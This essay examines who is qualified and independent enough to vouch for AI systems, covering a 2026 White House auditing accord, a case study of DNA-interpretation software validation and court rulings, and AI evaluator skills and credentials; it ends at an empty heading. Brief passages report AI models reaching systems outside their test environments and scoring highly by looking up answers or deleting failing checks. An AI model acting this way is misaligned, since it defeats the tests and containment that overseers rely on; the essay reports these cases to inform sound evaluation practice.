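# Who Is Qualified to Vouch for an AI System, and Who Pays Them

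## What it means to vouch for an AI system

To vouch for an AI system is to tell other people that it is accurate, safe or fair, knowing that they may act on the statement. Buyers, courts, regulators and insurers can seldom check the statement themselves, so they depend on the skill of the person who makes it and on that person's freedom to report bad news. Very often the company that built the system employs that person, or chooses and pays them and decides what they may see. Accountants and forensic scientists have long faced this problem. In December 2026, six of the largest AI companies face it too, because they have promised to hire outside auditors before the end of the month.

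### The White House accord

The promise dates from the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that companies should set up if they train and deploy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

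The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.) An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Each company is also to bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026) to judge whether the controls and the monitoring work as they should. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems in them.

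The accord contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those that followed on 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee that meets in January could easily have no outside report to read. The order is also a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards against which the auditor would presumably measure it.

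The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories left room for legal requirements, writing that it could eventually be sensible to "codify these steps".

The accord also does not define its terms. Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, criticises it in *Schellman CEO* for having no rule on who qualifies to make an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour one finding. (Some laws, such as New York City's on automated hiring tools, do define independence.) Two developers could therefore keep the same promise, one with a rigorous assessment and the other with a lenient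 one, and their customers would struggle to know how much to trust each report.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so Desai has a stake in the remedy she proposes. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would tend to send work to firms that already hold the credentials. Readers don't have to trust her as much on the diagnosis, because they can check it against the accord's few sentences. The same omission also appeared three years earlier, in the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Some of those commitments called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that they gave no detail on who would do the auditing.

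### Four roles, and how one company can fill three

Vouching for an AI system involves a developer, an evaluator, a payer and a relying party. The developer builds the system, and is also its vendor when it sells the system to others. The evaluator examines the system and reports on it. The payer funds the examination. The relying party acts on the report, and may be a buyer, a court, a regulator, an insurer or the public.

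A company that sells hospitals a program for spotting tumours on chest X-rays might have its own engineers test the program and put the results in its sales brochure. The company is then the developer, evaluator and payer. If the hospital objects and the company hires a laboratory to repeat the tests, the evaluator is a separate organisation, but the developer still picks and pays it. This "auditee pays" arrangement is also the norm in financial auditing. If the hospital hires the laboratory instead, the laboratory works for the party that a wrong report would harm, though the developer can still refuse to give it access to the program.

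Under the accord, one company is again both developer and payer, and it is also the first relying party. It builds the model and hires the auditor, and the only recipient that the four layers name for the auditor's report is a committee of the company's own board. Customers and the public see the report later, and only if the company chooses to publish it. Reporting to a board is useful because directors who do not run the models from day to day can act on a bad report, and financial auditors deal with a board committee too. But a listed company must also publish its financial auditor's opinion, whereas the four layers do not require the company to publish the AI auditor's report.

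### Validation, evaluation and audit

Validation means measuring how well a system does a stated task under stated conditions, including its error rates. For the X-ray program, it would measure the share of tumours the program misses and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, on images from particular kinds of scanner. The figures may not hold for other scanners or other patients.

An audit examines a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a written conclusion. The X-ray company's auditor might never run the program. She might check that the engineers kept their test images separate from their training images and logged the failures, and that someone with the power to stop a release read the log. "Evaluation" is a looser term that covers both activities, as well as exploratory work with no pass mark, such as finding out whether a model can help someone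 break into a network.

The companies have promised slightly different things at different times. In September they agreed that an outsider would assess whether their controls operate as intended, which is an audit. In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That sounds more like continuing tests of the models. A firm that is very good at checking controls can have no idea how to test a model. A good result on the controls also shows little about the model, since controls can operate exactly as intended and still miss a danger that nobody designed them to catch.

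The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that auditors should assess both whether a system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it and whether its processes, controls and performance match the developer's claims. They should also examine the quality of the data, monitoring after release, and whether the developer has kept enough documentation for an outsider to answer these questions. One organisation told NTIA that if auditors are to be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That is hard to do without agreed standards, and auditors must then weigh many factors instead. Readers can make sense of such an audit only if the auditor discloses its scope and method, and NTIA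 called this disclosure critical.

### Third parties, accreditation and certification

In a first-party examination, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party examination, the buyer or someone acting for the buyer examines it. A third party neither built the system nor is buying it. A third party is not necessarily independent, because independence means freedom from financial, personal and contractual ties that could change what the evaluator finds or reports. The laboratory that the X-ray company hires is a third party, but it may depend on that company for much of its income.

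Even a government evaluator's independence can be in doubt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous and still not be independent of industry influence. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can walk away from an evaluator it dislikes, and both of them know it, though this is not evidence that anyone has softened a finding.

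Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. Certification is a formal statement that a person, product or management system meets a standard. A laboratory is therefore accredited, while an X-ray program, a company's quality procedures or an individual auditor can be certified. It is worth checking exactly what a certificate covers, because one for a company's management system shows that the company has procedures for handling risk but gives no error rate for any product.

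Desai describes a new offering from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the AI standards and insurance firm AIUC. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which is an accountant's report on a company's security and related controls, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Credentials for the auditors themselves have been slower to arrive. In *Ecosystem Requirements*, NTIA said that certification for AI auditors still needed to be developed and recommended that the government help create it, one of several proposals for overseeing auditors.

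### Competence and independence

Readers of an evaluation report need to know whether the evaluator was competent enough to find a fault and independent enough to report it. They can seldom tell from the report itself, because a clean report could mean that the system is sound, that the evaluator missed a fault, or that the evaluator found one and kept quiet.

A rough calculation shows how the two qualities combine. Let *c* be the chance that the evaluator finds a serious fault when there is one, and *r* the chance that it reports a fault it has found. The chance that a real fault reaches the reader is then *c* × *r*. Suppose, with invented figures, that one system in five has a serious fault and that evaluators never raise false alarms. If *c* and *r* are both 0.9, the evaluator reports 81% of faults, and a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden fault from 20% to about 4.5%. Now take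 a more skilled evaluator, with *c* at 0.95, which depends so heavily on the developer that *r* is only 0.1. It reports fewer than one fault in ten, and its clean report lowers the chance of a hidden fault only to about 18%. The additional skill has bought the reader almost nothing. A scrupulously honest evaluator that hardly ever finds anything is just as little use. (The sum is too tidy in one respect. Pressure can affect where an evaluator looks as well as what it reports, so *c* and *r* are not really separate quantities.)

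Choosing an evaluator is hard because the people who know most about a model are generally the people who built it, so they aren't independent. They know what went into the training data, have watched earlier versions fail, and can test internal versions that nobody outside can reach. NTIA accepted that a company's own assessment benefits from this access, and judged in 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones. Trump made a similar point after the signing, telling reporters that the models are very complex and that it is very hard for someone to come and get into them.

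Those same people have the most to lose from a bad result, because their pay depends on the product and the work under examination may be their own or a friend's. NTIA warned that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, and cited a comment from the engineers' association IEEE, which saw "a clear conflict of interest" in letting developers certify their own software. The agency concluded that self-assessment is valuable but unlikely to be sufficient. It also recorded a software industry group's argument that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. The group represents companies that would have to publish, so its argument deserves some skepticism, but it is plausible. It is a reason to have both a frank internal team and a separate outsider, which the accord calls for.

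An outside evaluator can learn a system as well as the developer's own staff, but most ways of doing so tie it to the developer. It can ask for access, which the developer grants and can restrict. It can hire the developer's former staff, who still have friends there and possibly shares. It can work for the same developer for years and learn its systems well, but by then it may need next year's contract. Or it can help design the safety controls and know them as well as anyone, but then it ends up reviewing its own work. Desai gives this last case as her example of an evaluator whose objectivity deserves scrutiny.

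Elon Musk has proposed that rival AI companies test each other's models before release, which would avoid relying on developers to vouch for their own models (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). Rivals have the skill to do this and do not depend on the tested company's fees. But a company would have a reason to find fault, because it gains when a competitor's launch is delayed, and also a reason to be lenient, because that competitor will be testing the company's own next model. It is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger, and the answer might well change from one release to the next.

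Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. She holds that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A developer that has to hire by 31 December may therefore need two firms, or one firm willing to state in writing which part of the assessment it cannot do.

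## Deciding what must be validated, and by whom: the case of DNA software

Before a company hires an evaluator, or a buyer decides whether to believe one, somebody has to write down exactly what the developer claims and find out who produced the evidence for it. A claim like "the system is accurate" is too vague to test. Software for interpreting DNA is a useful example because scientists, lawyers and judges have argued for a decade about two programs, TrueAllele and STRmix, and much of the argument is on the public record. Both programs are statistical models and have little in common with a chatbot, but a jury that hears their results is in roughly the same position as the buyer of an AI system. The jurors are given an impressive number they cannot check, and most of the people who have tested the software either built it or use it.

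### What the software calculates

People leave skin cells on the things they touch, so a swab from the grip of a gun may hold DNA from three or four people. A laboratory copies the DNA at a standard set of locations where people tend to differ, and charts the lengths of the copied fragments as peaks. A person has at most two variants at each location, one from each parent, so a clean sample from one person is fairly easy to read. In a mixture, two people may share a variant, and their peaks merge. The copying process also creates small false peaks beside the real ones, and when the sample contains only a few cells, a real variant may not show up. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2024 review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, compares the job to separating several fingerprints left on top of one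 another.

TrueAllele and STRmix are "probabilistic genotyping" programs. An analyst tells the program how many people probably contributed to the sample. The program then works through a huge number of ways in which their profiles could combine, and gives more weight to the combinations that would explain the peaks well. Finally it compares the suspect's profile with the result and calculates a likelihood ratio:

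LR = (probability of these DNA results if the suspect contributed) ÷ (probability of the same results if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the results would be a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA were in the sample than if it were not. A ratio below 1 means that the results would be more probable without the suspect's DNA. It is easy to mistake the ratio for the odds that the suspect contributed DNA. Those odds equal the ratio multiplied by the odds based on the other evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the suspect is one of 10,000 people equally likely to have handled the gun. The odds on the suspect start at 1 to 9,999, and a ratio of 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

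Judges also misinterpret the ratio, which concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not who committed the crime. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that the ratio in effect "compares the probability of his guilt against a presumption of innocence". But a suspect's DNA could be on a gun because he shook hands with the person who held it.

### What the scientific advisers asked for

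In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that many forensic disciplines lacked a solid foundation (Press, *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*). The committee called for research on "demonstrating the validity of forensic methods", and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) made a similar demand in 2016 (Butler 2021, *NIST DNA Mixture Report*).

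PCAST distinguished between foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if experiments have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit the intended use. It has validity as applied if the laboratory in a given case could use it properly and did so. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, gives an example from 2025 in its case summary of *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. Six biological relatives had used the same comforter, and relatives share so many genetic variants that their mixed DNA is unusually hard to untangle. The judge excluded the DNA evidence because of gaps in what that laboratory could do and because the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed.

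PCAST thought probabilistic genotyping was a major improvement on an analyst's subjective judgment, but it wanted evaluators to check whether the methods are scientifically valid and whether the software implements them correctly. It also wanted the testing to be done by groups "not associated with the software developers". In 2016, it concluded that published studies supported some of the programs for mixtures of three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and that there was enough DNA for the method. PCAST did not think anyone had yet shown that the programs worked outside that range.

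The developers replied with more tests. The New Zealand institute behind STRmix tested it with the FBI and NIST on mixtures of up to six people, in a 2024 study that Butler and colleagues summarise, and TrueAllele's defenders can cite a peer-reviewed study of mixtures with up to ten contributors. New Jersey's prosecutors also argued that the scientific community had rejected the PCAST report. More testing properly addresses the complaint about range, and the 2016 limits are now a poor guide to what the programs can do. But the new tests don't address the complaint about authorship if the developers also run them.

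### Who wrote the studies

TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh that Mark Perlin co-founded. The prosecutors in the Pickett case relied on 36 validation studies of it. Two computer scientists who supported the defence, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the court that 35 of them involved current or former employees of Cybergenetics or law enforcement agencies, as authors or other participants. Because that count combines the two groups, it may overstate the company's own share. A police laboratory earns nothing from sales of TrueAllele, but it still has a stake in the software's validation because it wants its results to stand up in court.

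A more recent count appears in the opinion by Bove (2026) in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a gun case in the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. The government could list 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the government's expert, the founder of Cybergenetics, had co-written seven of those. He also gave the court the program's false-positive rate, 0.005%, from a study he had run with Virginia's state laboratory in 2014.

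STRmix has a different kind of owner. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist at a government institute in New Zealand, created it in 2011, and the licence fees support the institute. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, counted more than 50 peer-reviewed articles about STRmix, "at least two" of them by people with no connection to its development. According to a filing that NACDL has published, the defendant's lawyers found that Buckleton was an author of 18 of the 19 studies that the government cited from his website. Lawyers made some of these counts for clients, and "at least two" is a minimum. But the government had good reason to present any independent studies it had, and in both cases it presented very few.

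None of this shows that the studies are wrong. But a developer who runs a study decides which samples to include, how to set up the program and which results to write about, and even an honest developer can tilt the outcome with each of these choices. Readers could correct for that if the data were public.

### What NIST was able to check

NIST tried to establish how reliable the interpretation of DNA mixtures is, using only publicly available evidence. It published a draft in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. The final review found that public validation data "does not have the detail" that an outsider would need to judge how reliable the practices are. Butler and colleagues found only 20 summaries of laboratories' own validation studies of DNA mixture software. Many showed the results as graphs without giving the likelihood ratios, and some omitted the number of samples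 tested. The FBI's quality standards require laboratories to do these studies, and an outside auditor must approve each study once, but laboratories do not have to publish them.

Several laboratories responded to the draft by inviting the NIST team to look at their data in private. The team declined. Butler and colleagues wrote that after a private review, readers would have to trust the NIST team instead of the laboratory. AI developers often make a similar offer to an evaluator they choose. Such a review is useful, but everyone else still has to rely on the evaluator's word.

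The final version is more cautious than the draft on one point, the overall reliability of the methods. The team had hoped to assess it but concluded that nobody could, even with better data, because a sample has no single true likelihood ratio to compare an answer against, and because reliability varies too much with the difficulty of the sample. To judge the result in a particular case, a reader therefore needs test results from known samples about as complex as the one in the case. NIST listed 14 items that a study should publish for each sample, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, the program's settings and the likelihood ratio.

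The missing data do not prove that the laboratories' work is bad, as Butler and colleagues point out, but the public results for hard samples are not reassuring. In one recent proficiency test with a four-person mixture, analysts put the number of contributors at anywhere from three to five and obtained ratios from 10² to 10²⁸. Seven results wrongly pointed away from people whose DNA was in the mixture. The analysts used several programs and compared different hypotheses, which explains part of the spread, but laboratories differ in the same ways in real cases.

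### One sample, two programs

Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which analysts ran the same evidence through both STRmix and TrueAllele. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on which population supplied the comparison figures. A juror might give little weight to 24 to 1, but would probably treat a million to one as proof that the suspect's DNA was not there.

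Thompson went through the programs' results location by location and traced the gap between them to small differences in how the programs model the data, in the mixture proportions they estimated, and in the threshold below which a peak does not count. TrueAllele had also used an improvised procedure at some locations.

Cybergenetics (2023) replied that both programs were right. It said that STRmix had used only about 10% of the data, too little for a firm answer, and that STRmix's results became more exclusionary when it received more of the peaks. This explanation is reasonable, though it comes from the company whose product was under attack. Thompson was not disinterested either. According to Cybergenetics, the prosecutor had retained him, and TrueAllele's result was bad for the prosecution. They disagree partly about whether the faintest peaks are signal or noise. The way to find out,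 as Thompson recommends, is to run both programs on samples of known origin that closely resemble the one in the case.

Two validated programs can give very different ratios because a validation study mostly checks whether the ratio points in the right direction. Scientists mix DNA from known people, run the program, and see whether contributors get high ratios and everyone else gets low ones. If the suspect had not contributed, ratios of 24 to 1 and a million to 1 against his being a contributor would both count as correct, and both programs would pass.

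The size of a program's ratios can be partly checked. If the ratios are correct, their average for people who did not contribute should be 1. A ratio of *x* or more in favour of a non-contributor should then turn up no more than once in *x* comparisons, because a higher rate would push the average above 1. By the same reasoning, when TrueAllele is tested on people who did contribute, it should produce a ratio of 1.2 million *against* them no more than once in 1.2 million comparisons.

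No laboratory will mix that many samples. One of the more open studies in the NIST review, a comparison of STRmix across three laboratories, had 913 results for known contributors. It had 56,857 for non-contributors, who are easy to test because a computer can compare any number of strangers with the same mixture. The very large ratios therefore depend on the model's assumptions about how peaks behave, and experiments can support them only indirectly. In the Anderson case, TrueAllele's ratio was 11.5 trillion, and the government's expert put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion, a figure that did not come from counting errors.

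Thompson's case is a single sample. Greenspoon and colleagues (2024), whose study the NIST review summarises, compared the two programs 152 times on 48 mock mixtures. The two ratios were within a factor of 100 in 79 of the comparisons and differed by a factor of 10,000 or more in 40. Most of the large gaps would not have changed an analyst's conclusion, and Greenspoon and colleagues judged that only 14 comparisons, or 9%, differed in a way that mattered. In one of these, the two programs did give opposite answers. The mixture contained DNA from four people, and the DNA of the person who contributed the least had degraded. STRmix's ratio was more than a million to one in favour of that person's presence, and TrueAllele's was more than ten million to one against it. At least one of those ratios was badly misleading, and a certificate stating that the program was validated would not have shown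 which.

### Two courts in 2021

American courts have had to decide how much of this a defendant may examine. Police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. Perlin testified for two days as the state's expert at a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code.

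Perlin answered that more than thirty studies and publications made reviewing the code unnecessary, and that reading its roughly 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years. But the company did offer to let an expert read the code on its computer, under supervision and on video. The expert could take notes only by hand and would owe an automatic $1 million for any breach. The trial judge sided with the prosecution. In February 2021 the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access, under a protective order, to the code and to testing records, bug reports and change logs.

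The court reasoned that validation studies could not show whether the program did what its designers had described, which was the second of PCAST's two demands. It relied heavily on what had happened to FST, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had built and used in thousands of prosecutions. Outsiders who obtained the code found that FST dropped some locations from its calculation without telling the user, which could overstate the evidence against a suspect. There was also a suggestion that this step had entered the code after the validation study. A civil-society group, Upturn, raised the same worry about Pickett's case, where the version of TrueAllele was newer than every study the state had cited. (Some of the briefs also listed errors in STRmix. STRmix (2021) responded within two weeks that part of this information was incorrect, so FST is the safer example.)

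A month later the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided the case of Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon charged with possessing a pistol that police had found in a chest belonging to his roommate. A swab of the pistol held DNA from three people. The third had contributed 7% of it, eight or nine cells' worth, which is far below PCAST's 20% minimum. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favor of this person being Gissantaner. The trial judge appointed two experts, who agreed that STRmix was reliable in general but disagreed about whether it was reliable on this sample. She excluded the evidence, according to Duke Law (2020) mainly because the Michigan State Police laboratory had not properly validated the program for samples that complex.

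The appeals court let the evidence in. Sutton wrote that peer review, under the federal test for scientific evidence, "does not demand independent authorship", because the anonymous referees are independent. He also cited a study that compared STRmix's results with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. The program wrongly included about 1% of them, mostly with low ratios. He considered disputes about whether the testing was adequate to be generally a matter for cross-examination.

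A court could follow both rulings, because they decided different questions. New Jersey's judges decided what the defence could see in order to challenge TrueAllele at the reliability hearing, and did not find the program unreliable. The Sixth Circuit decided whether a jury could hear a result. The rulings do differ on how far to trust studies in which the developer took part, and since 2021 most courts seem to have agreed with the Sixth Circuit. In March 2025 the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) refused to exclude STRmix evidence in a murder case. In March 2026 the Third Circuit admitted TrueAllele and refused the defence its source code. Bove called the program "reliable enough" and noted that the defence had received the algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and had been free to run the program itself on about 27,000 other profiles. Defence experts had by then read TrueAllele's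 code in another case. One of them testified for Anderson and, although he had wanted more access, named no specific error in the code.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times after a challenge. That count is weak evidence for a buyer, because courts cite each other. New York's highest court warned in 2020, in a case about FST, that repeated rulings do not establish reliability, and that support should come from scientists with "no professional interest in its acceptance". The legal threshold is also deliberately low, because a jury will hear the other side's expert afterwards. The buyer of an AI system gets no cross-examination, and so should ask for more evidence than a court does.

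### The case for letting developers test

Developers know their products best, and they also have practical reasons to do the testing themselves. An outsider may set the program up badly, or the developer may later claim that they did. When NIST researchers compared STRmix with a rival program, EuroForMix, on 428 mixtures, Buckleton and colleagues objected to the thresholds and input files the researchers had used. Testing is also expensive. Somebody has to collect DNA from consenting volunteers, mix it in hundreds of combinations and process every sample, and few people outside the company or its customers have a reason to pay for that. A new product may have no outside users, so the first studies will nearly always come from its developer.

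Peer review helps less than Sutton's opinion implies. A referee reads the submitted paper, and normally does not rerun the experiment or learn about samples the researchers left out. Butler and colleagues found that published studies often lacked the detail an independent reader would need, and referees may have had no more. Of TrueAllele's 42 validation studies, 34 had not gone through peer review.

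The dispute over the 428 mixtures suggests a better arrangement. The NIST researchers used a public set of samples and disclosed their settings, so the developers could say exactly what they thought was wrong and the researchers could answer point by point. Other teams have since run their own programs on the same mixtures. Developers can participate fully in this kind of testing, and readers can look at the results without first deciding whom to trust. It seems reasonable to accept a developer's study as the first evidence for a claim, but to wait for an outsider's study before relying on the claim for anything that could do serious harm.

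### What to ask of an AI validation study

Deciding what to validate starts with the task. The maker of a program that reads chest X-rays might claim that it "detects tumours", but a hospital may want to use it to decide which scans a doctor reads first, and good results on one task do not guarantee good results on the other. For a chatbot, refusing a dangerous request once is a different task from refusing somebody who keeps rephrasing it for a week.

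The next step is to compare the range of conditions in the study with the hardest cases the system will be used on. For the X-ray program, these might be small tumours on images from an old scanner. The version matters too, probably even more than it did for Pickett, because developers update AI models often and a small change can alter behaviour that nobody was checking.

The error rates should cover both missed cases and false alarms, and should be reported separately for easy and hard cases, because a good average can hide a terrible result on the hard ones. The number of tests also matters. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A system with a perfect score on 300 cases could therefore still make one error in every hundred, and no study of that size can support a claim of one error in a million.

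Checking authorship means finding out who chose the test cases, ran the system, paid for the work and decided to publish it, and then counting the studies in which neither the developer nor a customer did any of these things. If there are none among forty, the forty studies are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

Releasing test data is harder for AI than for DNA software. Ideally the developer publishes the result for every test case, along with the system's settings, so that others can recompute the error rates. But developers can train models on published test questions, which makes the questions useless as a test, and nobody should publish detailed results on how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. In these situations, an outside body can hold the test cases and publish the scores and the method. Readers then have to trust that body, so its ties matter as much as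 the developer's.

The final questions are whether anyone has replicated the result with their own test cases, and whether a different tool gives the same answers on the same cases. Dozens of studies supported the two DNA programs, but only a direct comparison revealed a mixture on which they gave opposite answers.

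## Testing whether an evaluator is competent

An outsider's study is better evidence than the developer's only if the outsider knows how to test, and buyers find that hard to judge. "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work," says Shea Brown, head of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators. They could also ask for a credential, or for the evaluator's results on cases where somebody else already knew the answer. Those results are much better evidence of competence than a credential, but they are also much harder to get.

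### What an AI evaluator needs to know

AI evaluation takes at least six kinds of skill, and people seldom learn them all in one job. Test design comes first, because an evaluator has to decide what to measure and then find or write questions that measure it. Benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers publish, often don't cover what the evaluator needs to measure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom about a client in the car industry that worried its AI system would distract drivers. No benchmark covered that, so her team had to design a test.

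The next skill is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a task because the prompt confused it, because the evaluator gave it too little time to reason, or because it refused to try. An evaluator who stops there will report that the model can't do something it can, which is a dangerous mistake if the task is breaking into a power station. In July 2026 government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published guidance on this for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The network also warns against the opposite mistake, which is to adjust the prompts until the model does well on the very questions that will produce the final score. It suggests playing with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of them, and keeping the other 20–30% unseen until the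 end. (With a benchmark of 100 questions, the published result would then rest on 20 or 30 of them.)

Evaluators need statistics because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The network wants them to repeat each question, report the uncertainty, and, if another AI model marked the answers, compare a sample of its marks with human judgment. They should also read the transcripts, since some models score highly by looking up the answers online or deleting the check they were failing.

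An evaluator needs security skills to protect unreleased models and secret test questions, and to keep the model inside the test. In 2026, models reached outside systems during tests even though their developers had far more staff for this work than most evaluators have. An evaluator also needs to know the field where the system will be used. A radiologist can tell which missed tumours would have killed someone, and Chowdhury points out that a product for teenagers needs different tests from the same product for adults. Finally, an evaluator should follow audit practice by sampling records, verifying what staff say, and keeping notes that another auditor could follow.

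The network's guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written. It doesn't explain how to build a new test, interpret the results, attack a model's safeguards, or find out whether a model is inclined to misbehave. It also leaves most questions about AI agents to other publications, though the network plans to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An evaluator could follow all of the guidance and still be unqualified for much of the work that the six companies in the White House accord have to hire for this month.

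### Lead auditors and specialists

Few organisations have all six skills. As Desai pointed out, technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and most pathogen experts belong to neither group. Many people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, which rules them out of some roles.

The usual answer is to use a team. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. For example, a large accounting firm might lead while one small company tests the model and another tries to break into the developer's network. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that would get such contracts, but it is hard to see how else anyone could do the work soon.

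A team can leave gaps between its specialties. In the example, the network specialists and the model testers might each assume that the other group is checking whether somebody could poison the training data. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the security findings, even when another firm has a separate contract for them, so that she can look for gaps like this. She must also know enough about each specialty to tell a good subcontractor from a bad one. The buyer had the same problem in choosing an evaluator, and if the lead auditor can't solve it, her signature doesn't show that the team is competent.

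### What the credentials prove

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories. To accredit a laboratory, an outside body sends assessors to check its methods, equipment, records and staff, and the laboratory has to take regular proficiency tests. The accreditation applies only to the kinds of testing listed in its scope. Accreditation for measuring the error rate of speech recognition, for example, would not show that a laboratory can test whether a chatbot can help someone poison another person.

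ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a standard for firms that audit AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. Accreditation under it shows that a firm knows how to audit those procedures, but the firm may not know how to test a model. Accounting firms are moving into this work. One American firm received accreditation in July 2026, according to *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

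Individuals can get certificates too. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers the AAIA to people who already hold an audit qualification and pass an exam on auditing AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the AIGP, an exam on AI law, risk and governance. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, trains and examines people in applying them. Passing an exam is decent evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and the rules, but weaker evidence that they would notice a fault in an unfamiliar system without being told there was one.

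A course certificate is even weaker evidence of competence. In April 2026 AICPA and CIMA (2026), which represent accountants, launched an AI training programme for finance professionals. IT Brief UK reports that it carries up to 42 credits of continuing education and a certificate of completion. The course may be very good, and AICPA and CIMA do not present it as a licence to evaluate AI. But a client who sees "certified" on somebody's profile may not ask whether the person passed an exam, watched some videos or found a fault planted as a test.

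Other credentials certify a product, and can be mistaken for evidence that the firm behind it is a competent evaluator. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) dates the joint offering from AICPA and AIUC to October 2026. The offering covers a company's AI systems and agents, and includes an agent certification called AIUC-1. For that certification, KPMG's document-capture agent went through more than 900 technical tests, which KPMG told CFO Dive revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. AIUC's co-founder said in KPMG's announcement that the firm was showing the rigor it encourages in others, but the tests were of KPMG's agent and would not help a developer decide whether KPMG's auditors can find faults in somebody else's. Firms that audit to AIUC-1 get a separate accreditation, and the accounting firm Sensiba has announced a provisional one.

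Some governments and researchers want to go further. The British government said in September 2025 that it would convene a group to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, as steps towards certifying people in the profession. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the system. These measures would make it easier to screen out people who know nothing, but how much more they would do depends on whether candidates have to find real faults and who checks their work.

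### An accredited laboratory that failed

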